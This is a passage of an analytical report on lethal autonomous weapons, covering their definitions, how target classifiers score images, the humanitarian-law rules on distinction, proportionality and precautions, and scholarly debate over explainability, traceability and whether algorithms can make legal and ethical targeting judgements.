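# Explainability and traceability of lethal autonomous weapons, and the limits of algorithms in legal and ethical judgement

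## What an autonomous weapon is and what the law of attack requires

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), or autonomous weapon, is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human operator intervening. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs its use as it governs the use of rifles and bombs. IHL requires attackers to make judgements, such as whether the civilian harm expected from a strike would be "excessive", and there is no agreed formula for deciding this. Lawyers, engineers and philosophers disagree about whether an algorithm can make such judgements or help with them, and about whether the people who field a weapon must be able to trace and explain its outputs.

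States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's group of governmental experts (GGE) adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument, as its chair told the committee preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. By then, delegates had cut references to explainability and traceability from the draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). In November the treaty's members gave the experts two years to draw up an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

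The most careful definitions of the disputed terms "explainability" and "traceability" come from a 2024 paper by Christie, Ertan, Adomaitis and Klaus. They argue that armed forces should want both properties but not treat either as an absolute requirement.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Christie and colleagues adopt Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard's definition of an autonomous weapon as a machine that can adapt to its environment and switch flexibly between observing and engaging, so as to identify, select and physically attack targets without human intervention. The ability to adapt separates it from an automated weapon, which may work very fast but only towards narrow goals that programmers fixed in advance. Christie and colleagues add that no autonomous weapon of this kind existed when they wrote.

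The December 2025 draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Adaptation is not part of the description. A system still counts if a person sets the parameters of the target, or if its user only wants to destroy an object and nobody dies. Hours before the group adopted its final report, the chair stated for the record that the test is what a system "is capable of" doing, whatever purpose its designers intended (the quotation is from a machine-made transcript that the United Nations published, so the wording may be slightly off).

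The Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts radars, shows how the two definitions differ. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that its crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares what it detects with a stored library of hostile signatures, and dives when it finds a match. If the radar stops transmitting, it breaks off. The Harpy plainly fits the GGE's characterisation but probably not Taddeo and Blanchard's, because checking signals against a stored list is not much of an adaptation. Whether armies already own autonomous weapons therefore depends on the definition used. This report uses the GGE's wider sense from here on because it is more useful for legal questions, since an attacker's duties don't depend on how adaptive the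 weapon is. Autonomy doesn't require artificial intelligence either. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an explainer from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), notes that a sequence of pre-defined actions can be enough.

The rest of this report uses one example. A drone patrols a road some way behind a front line. Its camera picks up a canvas-covered lorry, which its software flags as a military vehicle. Whether the drone is an autonomous weapon depends on what can happen next.

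If an operator has to confirm the target before a drone can fire, there is a human *in the loop*. If the drone fires unless a supervisor stops it, the human is *on the loop*. If nobody is supervising, the drone operates *off the loop*. Drones of the last two kinds are autonomous weapons. The United States military defines the term the same way, expressly including systems that an operator supervises and can override.

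Who picked the target also matters. The United States (2020) described a missile that can recognise tanks. It called the missile semi-autonomous when an operator picks out a particular tank and fires at it, but autonomous when the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find a tank itself. The American test is based on how the weapon is used and the GGE chair's on what it can do, so the chair's test would seem to class the missile as autonomous in both cases. The chair did keep a related distinction between a specific group of targets that the attackers have picked out and a class of targets within which the system chooses. An order to strike the six lorries parked at a ford specifies a group, while an order to attack military lorries anywhere in the valley specifies a class and leaves the selection to the machine.

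Now suppose the drone carries no weapon. It flags the lorry on a screen, and an officer looks at the picture and decides whether to call in artillery. The software is then a decision-support system, which recommends a target or an action to a human who decides. UNODA gives a similar example of a vision system that draws a person's attention to notable objects but cannot act on them.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, disputes this boundary. It argues that software which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would include much of what others class as decision support. The legal boundary still seems worth keeping, because it matters whether a person can refuse. But CSIS has a point about the engineering. Exactly the same software can run in an armed drone and an unarmed one, and its output would be hard to explain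 in both for the same reasons.

### From an image to a decision

The software flags the lorry with a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Programmers wrote the sorting rule in older systems, whereas a learned classifier gets its rule from training on examples.

It works roughly like this. The camera delivers a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. A neural network passes those numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. At the end a single number *z* remains, and a standard formula squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

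*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Before any of this, engineers train the network by running it on thousands of images that people have labelled "military" or "civilian". After each batch, an optimisation procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This step is repeated many times.

Someone has to choose a threshold to turn the score into a decision. Suppose the lorry's image produces *z* = 2.3, which gives a score of about 0.91. The drone flags the lorry if the threshold is 0.90 but lets it pass if the threshold is 0.95. With a higher threshold, the drone wrongly flags fewer civilian lorries but misses more military ones. Training cannot determine how many missed targets are acceptable to avoid wrongly flagging one civilian, so a person decides this, usually before launch and without a particular lorry in view.

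The score may also differ from the probability that the lorry is military, though it is easily misread that way. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the drone flags 95% of military lorries and 2% of civilian ones. On a main road where one lorry in a hundred is military, 10,000 lorries will produce 95 correct flags and 198 wrong ones, so about two in three flagged lorries are civilian. On a supply track where half the lorries are military, the same drone at the same threshold will produce 4,750 correct flags and 100 wrong ones for the same number of lorries. The probability that a flagged lorry is military therefore depends on the share of military lorries in the traffic, and the classifier has no information about that share unless someone supplies it.

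The lorry's legal status depends on what it is for, but the camera registers canvas, mud, colour and shadow. Sari makes this point about another Israeli weapon, the SPICE-250, which learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and matches what its seeker detects against them. Its classification, Sari writes, relies on "proxy features standing in for the legally relevant ones". If most of the army lorries in the training pictures stood on dirt tracks, dirt may well raise the score, because training uses any feature that reduces error, whether or not it is legally relevant.

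An engineer who read every weight in the network still could not tell from them why it flagged the lorry. A weight of 0.037 between two units is a multiplier. It doesn't refer to canvas, dirt or anything else outside the network, and the score depends on a very large number of these multipliers acting together. Such a system is called a black box because people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot explain, in terms a person understands, how it gets from one to the other.

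### The rules an attacker must apply

The most relevant rules on attack are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Some military powers, including the United States and Türkiye, have not joined it. Most lawyers hold that its core rules on attack still bind every state as customary law. However, Türkiye told the GGE that joining the consensus did not mean it acknowledged the group's formulations as settled customary law.

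Under the duty of distinction in Article 48, attackers must direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An army transport lorry will normally qualify by its nature. A haulier's lorry qualifies by its use when it is carrying artillery shells, but probably doesn't the next day when it is carrying flour to a village.

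Under Article 50, an attacker who is in doubt whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. So doubt about the driver falls under Article 50, and doubt about the lorry falls under Article 52 if it looks like an ordinary commercial vehicle. Neither article puts a figure on doubt, so neither settles a choice between 0.90 and 0.95.

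The rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Compliance depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a strike that killed nobody may still have been unlawful.

Article 57 adds precautions for those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

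Finally, Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine, long before any battle, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. With learned software, it is not obvious when a weapon is "new", since retraining a classifier in effect produces a different one. The GGE on LAWS proposed in its December draft that states review any modification that significantly affects how a system identifies, selects and engages targets.

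Some words in these rules ask for a measurement, or at least an estimate of something measurable. Others ask for an evaluation.

| Rule | What someone can measure or estimate | What someone has to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Article 48, with 52) | What the lorry is, what it carries, where it is heading | Whether its contribution to military action is "effective" and the advantage of destroying it "definite" |
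| Doubt (Article 50, with 52) | How often the classifier errs on lorries like this one | How much doubt is enough to protect the driver and the lorry |
| Proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) | How many people are near the road, and how many the blast would probably kill or injure | What the military advantage is worth, and whether the harm would be "excessive" beside it |
| Precautions (Article 57) | The time left, the other sensors and munitions to hand | What is "feasible", given both military and humanitarian considerations |
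| Legal review (Article 36) | Error rates in tests, by terrain and weather | Whether those errors would make some or all uses unlawful |

The middle column can be very hard to fill in during a war, but what the lorry is carrying is a matter of fact, and a sensor reading of it can be right or wrong. Two careful officers could agree on every entry in that column and still disagree about whether the harm would be "excessive", and a better sensor would not resolve the disagreement. Deciding what is excessive is a qualitative judgement, which weighs context and values that have no agreed measure.

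Sari breaks the duty to verify into four tasks: gathering information about the target, assessing how reliable it is, characterising the target in law, and confirming that the target about to be hit is the one characterised, which he calls individuation. For the lorry, a lawyer can do the legal characterisation at a desk by agreeing that army transport lorries are military objectives, but that doesn't establish whether a particular lorry is one of them. (Sari's own example is a mobile rocket launcher that might turn out to be an ice-cream van.) If the drone selects its own targets, there is no particular lorry to check until after launch, and by then only the drone can check it. Sari argues that gathering and assessing information already mixes factual with legal determinations, so a machine that does this work is already making some legal determinations. He concludes that legal determinations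 can be delegated to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) rejects that conclusion and reserves them to people.

### Traceability, explainability, transparency and predictability

Under IHL, commanders should be able to show that their decisions to attack were reasonable. According to Sari, the appeals judges in the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić asked what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object, given the information available. A commander who relied on the drone's flag will want a better justification than a score of 0.91. The justification available depends on which of several properties the software has, and people often confuse these properties.

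Christie and colleagues distinguish between traceability, explainability and transparency. A process is *traceable* if someone can correlate certain outputs with certain inputs. It is *explainable* if it is traceable and someone can also put the correlation into meaningful words (a "semantic expression"). It is *strictly transparent* if those who run it make information about it public, and *fully transparent* if it is both explainable and strictly transparent.

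Traceability is therefore necessary but not sufficient for explainability, and explainability is necessary but not sufficient for full transparency. Strict transparency is separate from both traceability and explainability. A defence ministry could publish everything it knows about its drone and still be unable to explain the drone's decisions, because the classifier is a black box. Another ministry could have an excellent explanation and keep it secret. Christie and colleagues set strict transparency aside because armed forces rely on classified information, which nobody can sensibly require them to publish.

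Engineers replay the image of the lorry and mask parts of it one at a time. When they cover the canvas top, the score falls from 0.91 to 0.40. This correlates an output with part of the input, so the flag is traceable. If they can also say that the software flagged the lorry because its cover and wheels resemble those of army transports, the flag is explainable too. The definition requires only that somebody can put the correlation into words, not that those words accurately describe what happened inside the network. A plausible explanation about the canvas might satisfy it even if the score also depended heavily on the mud on the road.

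The authors are not entirely consistent about this. Early in the paper they write that a machine-learning algorithm would be explainable and traceable if all parties could observe its parameters in full. Under their later definitions that cannot be enough, because an engineer who observes the lorry classifier's parameters sees a long list of multipliers and no semantic expression of anything. The later definitions are the better standard for judging their claims.

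*Predictability* is how well people can foresee a system's behaviour and effects before they use it, whether or not they can explain them. If the drone has made the same few kinds of mistake across 50,000 test images of similar lorries on similar roads, its users can predict its error rate on the next such road quite well, even if they do not know why it errs. Conversely, a drone with the single rule "attack any vehicle that transmits on this frequency" is easy to explain, but its effects are hard to foresee because nobody knows who might use a captured radio. The December draft by the GGE on LAWS would prohibit using an autonomous weapon whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Users could meet that requirement with a system they cannot explain if the testing was good and the battlefield resembled the tests. The second condition is harder to meet, because an enemy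 who learns what the classifier responds to has good reason to change how lorries look.

Official texts also use "traceability" for two kinds of record that have little to do with inputs and outputs. The first covers how people built the system, including where the lorry pictures came from, who labelled them, and which version of the network passed which tests. The second covers who decided what, such as who approved the threshold of 0.90, who sent the drone to that road, and who, if anyone, confirmed the strike. An army can keep both records for a classifier that nobody can explain. It can also fail to record which officer chose the threshold, even if its engineers can trace every output of the classifier to a patch of pixels.

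## Two views on whether an algorithm can judge an attack

The officer who sets the drone's threshold at 0.90 decides part of a legal question hours before any lorry appears. Many lawyers and philosophers think a person must decide the rest at the time of the attack, by considering the particular lorry and the road it is on. Others think a machine could apply the law at least as well as a soldier, or that a commander can make the hard judgement beforehand and send the machine only where that judgement will still be valid.

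In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro separated the empirical question of whether a machine could make these decisions well enough from the moral question of whether it should make them at all, however well it does. People often treat these as one question. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), the ICRC similarly separates objections that depend on the limits of the technology from those that would apply however good it became. Several arguments for human judgement range from claims about what machines can't do to claims about what nobody should let them do. These arguments don't depend on each other, so refuting one doesn't refute the rest.

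### Why the judgement might need a person

Article 51 prohibits "excessive" harm without defining the word. Asaro contrasts this with chess, where nobody has to interpret the rules to know whether a move is legal. He reads IHL as giving combatants a duty to deliberate about the lives and property that each course of action may destroy, rather than a calculation to perform. He adds that people partly set the values on the two sides of a proportionality judgement as they make it. If he is right, a machine couldn't look up the correct answer, because no correct answer exists until somebody has judged.

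Asaro finds a similar difficulty in distinction, though it looks more like sorting. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three tests for this. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm in one causal step. It must also be designed to support one side against another.

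The guidance discusses a civilian who drives an ammunition lorry. He is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities if he is delivering to a firing position at the front, but not if he is driving the same load from a factory to a port. The lorry may be a lawful target on both journeys. The driver's life therefore counts as expected civilian harm only on the trip to the port, although the drone's picture of the lorry could be identical on both.

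A separate argument is that civilian harm and military advantage, which an attacker must weigh against each other, have no common unit. The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, splits proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose and aim a munition so that it does less incidental harm, and the US military already had software for this, known as "bugsplat". Sharkey imagines a strike near a school with 200 children, where using the right munition reduces the deaths from 200 to fifty. The hard problem is whether to strike at all if fifty children will die. He calls that decision qualitative and subjective, and wants an accountable commander to make it. The software outputs a number of deaths but has no way to convert it into military advantage.

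No one can list all the relevant facts in advance, either. Sharkey points out that the Harpy cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the example of a soldier who tells a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter by understanding what each intends. A programmer could add a rule about radars on school roofs, but could not write rules for facts nobody had thought of.

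Some of Sharkey's argument is now out of date. He thought limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances might arrive within fifty years, but weapons like the SPICE-250 already match what they detect against learned target types. He also argued that programmers have no definition of a civilian they could translate into code, since Protocol I defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. That was a good objection to hand-written rules, but a learned classifier needs only labelled examples, not a written definition. The people who label the examples then have to decide the doubtful cases themselves.

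The worry about unlisted facts has held up better, because training images can omit a situation just as easily as rules can. The Hamburg research institute GIGA (2026) still says that autonomous weapons cannot reliably distinguish fighters from civilians in cities. It bases this on how fighters and civilians mix there, not on measured error rates.

According to the argument from good faith, the proportionality rule depends on what the attacker expected, and software has no intentions, so it can't weigh harm against advantage in good faith or in bad. Asaro makes a related argument that commanders can pass authority to other people, whom they then have a duty to oversee, only because those people are responsible agents too. In his view, commanders can't pass that authority to a machine because it isn't a responsible agent.

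I think this is the weakest of the arguments as it stands. An artillery shell doesn't have to act in good faith, because the gunner does. If the officer who launched the drone honestly and reasonably expected it to hit only army lorries, a person with intentions formed the legally relevant expectation. The argument has force only when no human expectation covers the attack that took place.

The last argument concerns dignity. Heyns (2017) thinks that a person selected by a machine becomes an object to destroy, with no chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. He accepts that people stay in the wider loop even when a computer picks the target, since somebody activated the weapon. But he thinks the killing also compromises the dignity of the people in whose name it happens, because they lose the opportunity to make a moral decision. Human Rights Watch objects that the algorithms reduce people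 to data points. Asaro argues, in terms closer to law, that killing is legitimate only if it isn't arbitrary, and that nobody can guarantee this without human control and responsibility.

Artillery poses a problem for all of these arguments from dignity. A battery that fires at map coordinates gives the people there no chance to appeal to anyone, and the gunners never consider them as individuals. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, the philosopher Leonard Kahn argues that those who want a prohibition need some property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always inconsistent with dignity. Killing people whom nobody considered individually is not such a property, because artillery shells do it too. Robert Sparrow concedes in *Robots and respect* that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics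 have sometimes claimed, but he still thinks it is strong enough to justify a ban.

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer want campaigners to put dignity first, for tactical as well as philosophical reasons. They argue that a campaign based on machines' inability to tell civilians from combatants would lose its case once machines could do so.

The lawyer Markus Wagner draws on several of these arguments in *The Dehumanization of International Humanitarian Law* (2014). He questions whether the weapons are compatible with the principles of distinction and proportionality, and adds that there are important ethical reasons not to use them.

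The ICRC's position draws on both kinds of objection. Popular Science's *The International Community Is About To Debate Killer Robots* quotes an early ICRC statement that "decisions to kill and destroy are a human responsibility". Since 2021, the ICRC has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target people. It would allow others only against objects that are military by nature, where civilians are absent, within a bounded area and time, and with a person able to supervise and intervene.

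### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, bases his argument on how soldiers actually behave. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* he contends that robots may eventually cause fewer civilian casualties and less damage to property than human fighters do. He therefore thinks a ban would be premature, although armies should introduce the weapons carefully and in stages. His earlier book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), describes a design for keeping such a robot within the law.

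The central component is an "ethical governor", which Arkin named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It stands between the software that proposes actions and the weapon that carries them out. For the drone and the lorry, it would work roughly like this:

1. The control software proposes to fire at the lorry. Permission to fire is off by default.
2. The governor checks the proposal against two sets of constraints. Programmers derive the prohibitions from IHL ("do not attack medical vehicles") and the obligations from the mission's orders ("attack army lorries between the ford and the bridge"). The proposal survives only if no prohibition forbids it and at least one obligation requires it.
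3. The governor compares the evidence that the lorry is military with a threshold that people chose beforehand. At a threshold of 0.95, a lorry with 0.91 gets no further and the governor suppresses the shot.
4. If the evidence is sufficient, the software estimates the civilian harm from each available munition and aim point. It looks for a combination that does the job with the least harm. If every combination exceeds the harm that planners allowed for a target of that importance, it suppresses the shot.
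5. A separate component, the responsibility adviser, has a named person accept responsibility for the mission before launch. If an operator later overrides the governor's refusal, the system records who did it.

Arkin wants the governor to err towards holding fire. An army can accept losing a drone that waits for better evidence, whereas a soldier who waits may be killed. Asaro treats this willingness to sacrifice the machine as one of Arkin's main reasons for expecting robots to comply better than people.

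Arkin also proposed a variable called guilt, which Sharkey sets out as a rule:

if *V*<sub>guilt</sub> > *Max*<sub>guilt</sub>, then *P* = ∅

Here *V*<sub>guilt</sub> is a single number that rises whenever somebody tells the system it has committed a violation, *Max*<sub>guilt</sub> is a fixed limit, and *P* is the set of lethal actions open to the machine. When *V*<sub>guilt</sub> exceeds the limit, *P* becomes empty and the weapon stops firing. Sharkey compares the rule to a thermostat and would rather call the variable a "weapons disabler". He is right about the name, because guilt involves knowing that one had a duty, and a reader who accepts the word may credit the robot with conscience. The mechanism itself is still sensible, since it disables a weapon after repeated mistakes.

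Sharkey's more damaging objection is that the governor has no sensors. It depends on information from other systems, which engineers had yet to develop when he wrote, so it cannot itself distinguish a grandmother in a wheelchair from a tank. Better classifiers have weakened this objection without removing it. On a road with little military traffic, a governor that treats the classifier's score as the probability that a lorry is military will still approve attacks on many civilian lorries. Arkin's rules do make it easier to explain why the governor blocks an attack, because engineers can identify the constraint responsible. Explaining why it permits one still requires explaining the classifier's output.

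The governor also never decides what is excessive. People choose the evidence threshold in step 3 and the allowed harm in step 4, and the software compares numbers with those values. Whether the governor can satisfy the law therefore depends on whether the law allows people to make these judgements in advance.

### Making the judgement before launch

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), the military lawyer Michael Schmitt responds to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban by distinguishing a weapon that is unlawful in itself from an unlawful use of a lawful one. He argues that a weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers is still lawful if there are places to use it where there are no civilians. His examples are tanks in a remote desert and warships far from the shipping lanes.

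In *Out of the loop* (2013), he and Jeffrey Thurnher extended the argument to proportionality. Armed forces already estimate civilian harm by a set procedure, and a machine could run that procedure. The two lawyers doubted that a machine would soon be able to assess military advantage by itself. But people could set a conservative limit in advance on the civilian harm they would accept for a given type of target. People would still make the evaluative judgement, and the machine would apply it later.

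Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, reached a similar position in 2014 but with a stronger condition. He argued that IHL binds people, so the question is whether the people who programme and deploy a machine comply with it. He thought the main obstacle was judging military advantage. Destroying a bridge can lose its value in an afternoon if the commander changes the plan, so somebody would have to keep updating the machine on plans and operations.

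The warship example shows why the setting matters so much. A lawyer can establish at a desk that an enemy warship is a military objective by its nature. Its crew are mostly combatants, and if no other ship is near, the expected civilian harm is about zero, which isn't excessive beside any real military advantage. The machine hasn't solved the hard problem of comparing lives with military advantage, because in this setting there is almost no civilian harm to compare.

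The valley with the lorries is different because villagers use the road and some army drivers may be civilians. An officer who sets a limit of, say, one expected civilian death per lorry is judging what destroying a lorry is worth. But that limit would be the same whether the lorry was carrying blankets or the last shells for a battery that is firing on a town. Planners could set separate limits for different cargoes, but then the drone would have to identify what is under the canvas.

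Critics of the weapons accept some of this. GIGA distinguishes demilitarised zones, front lines and cities, and concedes that demilitarised zones are relatively straightforward because they contain few civilians. The ICRC's limits on area, time and type of target would permit an attack on an isolated warship. Schmitt would allow a machine to attack soldiers on foot in the desert, but the ICRC would not. There are no civilians around the warship or in the desert, so this disagreement is about dignity, or about soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, rather than about distinguishing civilians or weighing harm to them.

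Recent defenders make less sweeping claims than Arkin did. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a talk to a Red Cross conference, Conroy (2024) agreed that autonomous weapons could comply with IHL better than people do, but she worried about whether anyone would pay for the controls needed to achieve this. She also noted that these weapons can be highly reliable in a narrow range of lawful behaviour, and gave the example of close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship.

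Sari argues that targeting software already makes some legal determinations. This seems a sound objection to reserving all of them for people, but it doesn't settle whether people alone should decide if harm is "excessive".

### Frightened soldiers and calm machines

Human judgement also fails in combat, and soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger, exhaustion and revenge. Sharkey writes that a US Army report on the battlefield ethics of troops in Iraq helped prompt Arkin's project. According to GIGA's summary, proponents still say that machines could reduce atrocities by removing stress-impaired judgement from combat.

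Asaro has two answers. An operator who flies a drone by remote control isn't in danger either, so an army can remove much of the fear and still keep a person in control. And if a machine were better than soldiers at identifying civilians, the army could have it advise them without also giving it the authority to fire.

Having the algorithm advise a person works well when there is time to take advice. It doesn't help when an enemy jams the radio link, because the drone then has to act alone or not at all. Asaro would have it not act, which can leave people in danger if the lorries are carrying shells to a battery that is hitting a town. Nor does advice help much if the person merely approves what appears on a screen. Asaro says that a badly trained operator who confirms a stream of targets at speed may be no better than an automaton. For him, a human decision counts only if the person has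 time, training, relevant information and responsibility for the result. Some human attacks in wartime surely fail this demanding standard.

Devitt (2021), who now publishes as Conroy, argues for the other view in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. She writes that a system may be able to reason through many aspects of distinction and proportionality faster and more comprehensively than a person, and that this advantage in timely knowledge is a reason to consider its use ethically justified. The claim depends on how good the reasoning is, because a fast system can still misidentify targets if its classifier has learned to associate dirt tracks with army lorries.

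Soldiers also feel more than fear and anger. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre's *Army of None* about an Afghan girl with a herd of goats who circled Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The team didn't shoot her, but a machine with orders to attack every lawful target might have, because reporting the position arguably meant she was taking a direct part in the fighting. A programmer could cover this case with a rule against attacking children, but would know to do so only because the story is now famous.

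Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue in *Crimes of dispassion* that calm isn't the same as restraint. They think that systematic killing by machine dehumanises its targets and also erodes the moral constraints on the people who use the machines, because it turns killing into an authorised routine. They also think that supportive accounts too often idealise the weapons. They are partly right, since Arkin compares tired and frightened soldiers with a machine that doesn't exist yet, but his critics often compare an actual classifier with a soldier who is rested, attentive and well trained. Settling the matter would require recording the errors of soldiers and machines facing the same targets under the same conditions, and none of these works does that.

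### Whether a judgement made hours earlier still counts

Conroy points out that most modern weapons have a gap between the decision to use them and the impact. Devitt illustrates this with an archer who aims well, only for the wind to blow her arrow off course. She then imagines a child who walks into a building after someone has fired a missile at it. If the missile were an ordinary one, we would call the death terrible but not say that the person who fired had acted wrongly. A missile that could detect the child and turn away would do better by departing from the human's decision.

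Autonomy therefore affects the gap in two ways. It can let a weapon respond to events that the person who launched it never knew about. It also tempts commanders to make the gap much longer, since a drone, unlike a shell, can wait over a valley all morning.

Some invented numbers give a sense of the difference. At six in the morning an officer establishes that only the army is using the supply track. Suppose that in any hour there is a 2% chance that villagers start using it too. A shell that lands within a minute runs almost no risk on this account. After six hours the chance that the assumption has failed is

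1 − 0.98<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.11

or about one in nine. After two days it is 62%. The officer's judgement was as careful at the end as at the beginning, but it had become a judgement about a road that probably no longer existed in the form she had in mind.

The drone could watch for the change and suspend its attacks if it detects people on foot or ordinary cars. This works only for changes that the officer foresaw and the camera can pick up. If villagers fled in abandoned army lorries, everything in the picture would still match the order, and only someone who knew about the evacuation would realise that the order no longer made sense. The argument about unlisted facts therefore also applies to deciding when to stop.

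Such surprises also happen at sea. A warship's crew may surrender, or a damaged ship may be full of shipwrecked sailors, and IHL protects both. The surprises are fewer and easier to list at sea, which is a reason to prefer it, but they still need to be considered.

Asaro would reject most of these arrangements. He wants an informed human decision about the lives at stake in each use of force, though he would let negotiators consider exemptions for borderline cases such as missile defence. Schmitt can reply that Article 57 binds those who *plan* an attack as well as those who decide on it, so the law already recognises judgements made in advance. But the article also imposes a duty to call off an attack if a problem becomes apparent, and a commander who has set up the attack so that no one could notice a problem has not clearly complied.

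I find it more useful to ask how much of the attack the earlier judgement covered than whether it was a judgement at all. An officer who sends the drone after six identified lorries at a ford, with orders to return within twenty minutes, has considered that attack about as closely as a gunner considers his. If she orders it to destroy military lorries anywhere in the valley for a week, she has adopted a policy. It may be a reasonable one, but she hasn't decided about any particular lorry, and the machine does all of what Sari calls individuation. Limits on time, area and type of target make an order more like the one for the six lorries. Limits on time and area are also practical, because a machine can apply them using a clock and a map, without understanding anything.

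The international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, sees a deeper divide between those who would reinterpret or modify norms that get in the way of new weapons and those who hold that the principles behind those norms are not open to reinterpretation. This division doesn't quite describe Schmitt, who claims to apply the existing law as it stands. The 1977 text allows both his reading and a stricter one, because its drafters assumed that attackers would mostly be present at an attack, or at least aware of it as it happened.

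### What a perfect machine would settle

Several of these disputes are empirical, and tests could narrow them long before any machine was perfect. A drone that never mistook a civilian lorry for a military one, always predicted blast casualties correctly and noticed every change on the road would settle them. It would show that Sharkey's doubts about sensors were wrong, as was Human Rights Watch's claim that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a fighter. Arkin's comparison of machines with soldiers would come out in the machines' favour, and most of the objection to long gaps between launch and strike would disappear.

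It isn't clear what a perfect result would be for proportionality. Testers could check the drone's report of a lorry's cargo against the cargo itself, but they have no equivalent way to check a judgement of "excessive". As Asaro puts it, people who expect compliant machines are measuring technology that doesn't exist against a metric that doesn't exist either. Testers could ask a panel of experienced officers and score the machine on its agreement with them. A high score would show that the machine predicts what those officers would say, which might make it a very useful adviser, but it wouldn't show that the officers were right. Where the officers disagreed, the testers would have to choose whom to believe.

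The moral objections would also remain. Asaro says outright that no level of performance would make him accept a machine in place of a person in decisions about human rights, and Heyns would still object if the weapon followed every rule. Their opponents can reply that a civilian who lives because the machine made no mistake has gained more than dignity could have given her. That reply is strong when the alternative is a frightened soldier, but weaker when a person could have used the same machine as an adviser without losing anything by it.

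Wagner argues that autonomous weapons make it less risky and more politically acceptable for leaders to start or prolong a war. Whether he is right is an empirical question about how governments behave, so no test of a drone's accuracy could settle it. A drone that never hit the wrong target might even make the problem worse, since it would remove one more reason to hesitate.

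## The case for requiring explainability and traceability

Any weapon that armies field will make mistakes, so somebody has to decide when to rely on it. Many institutions and scholars think nobody can make that decision responsibly about a black box, so they want explainability and traceability to be conditions of using an autonomous weapon. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the ICRC gave legal compliance and ethical concerns as reasons for keeping weapons under human control. Both are also reasons to want explanations, since it is hard to control a machine without some idea of what it will do and why.

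In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes predictability from understandability. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if it does so for reasons they can grasp. According to Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, both properties also depend on the user's capacity to understand the system and on where it operates. The engineer who trained the classifier understands it better than the officer who launches the drone, and both can predict it more easily over a desert than over a market road. It therefore helps to ask who needs an explanation, and when.

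### Before deployment: testers and legal reviewers

Legal reviewers depend on testers to find out how often the drone errs and under what conditions. According to Spazian and colleagues, a review would have to measure the system's reliability where the army means to use it, and model its possible failures and their effects. Reviewers would also have to check that the training and test conditions closely match the planned operation, and judge whether the people involved could anticipate or respond to problems.

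Most of this is prediction, and engineers can measure an error rate without knowing what causes the errors. But tests reveal little about rare situations. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a test set contains 3,000 pictures of ordinary civilian lorries and 30 of lorries carrying refugees, and that an improved drone flags none of them. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest error rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is

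*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

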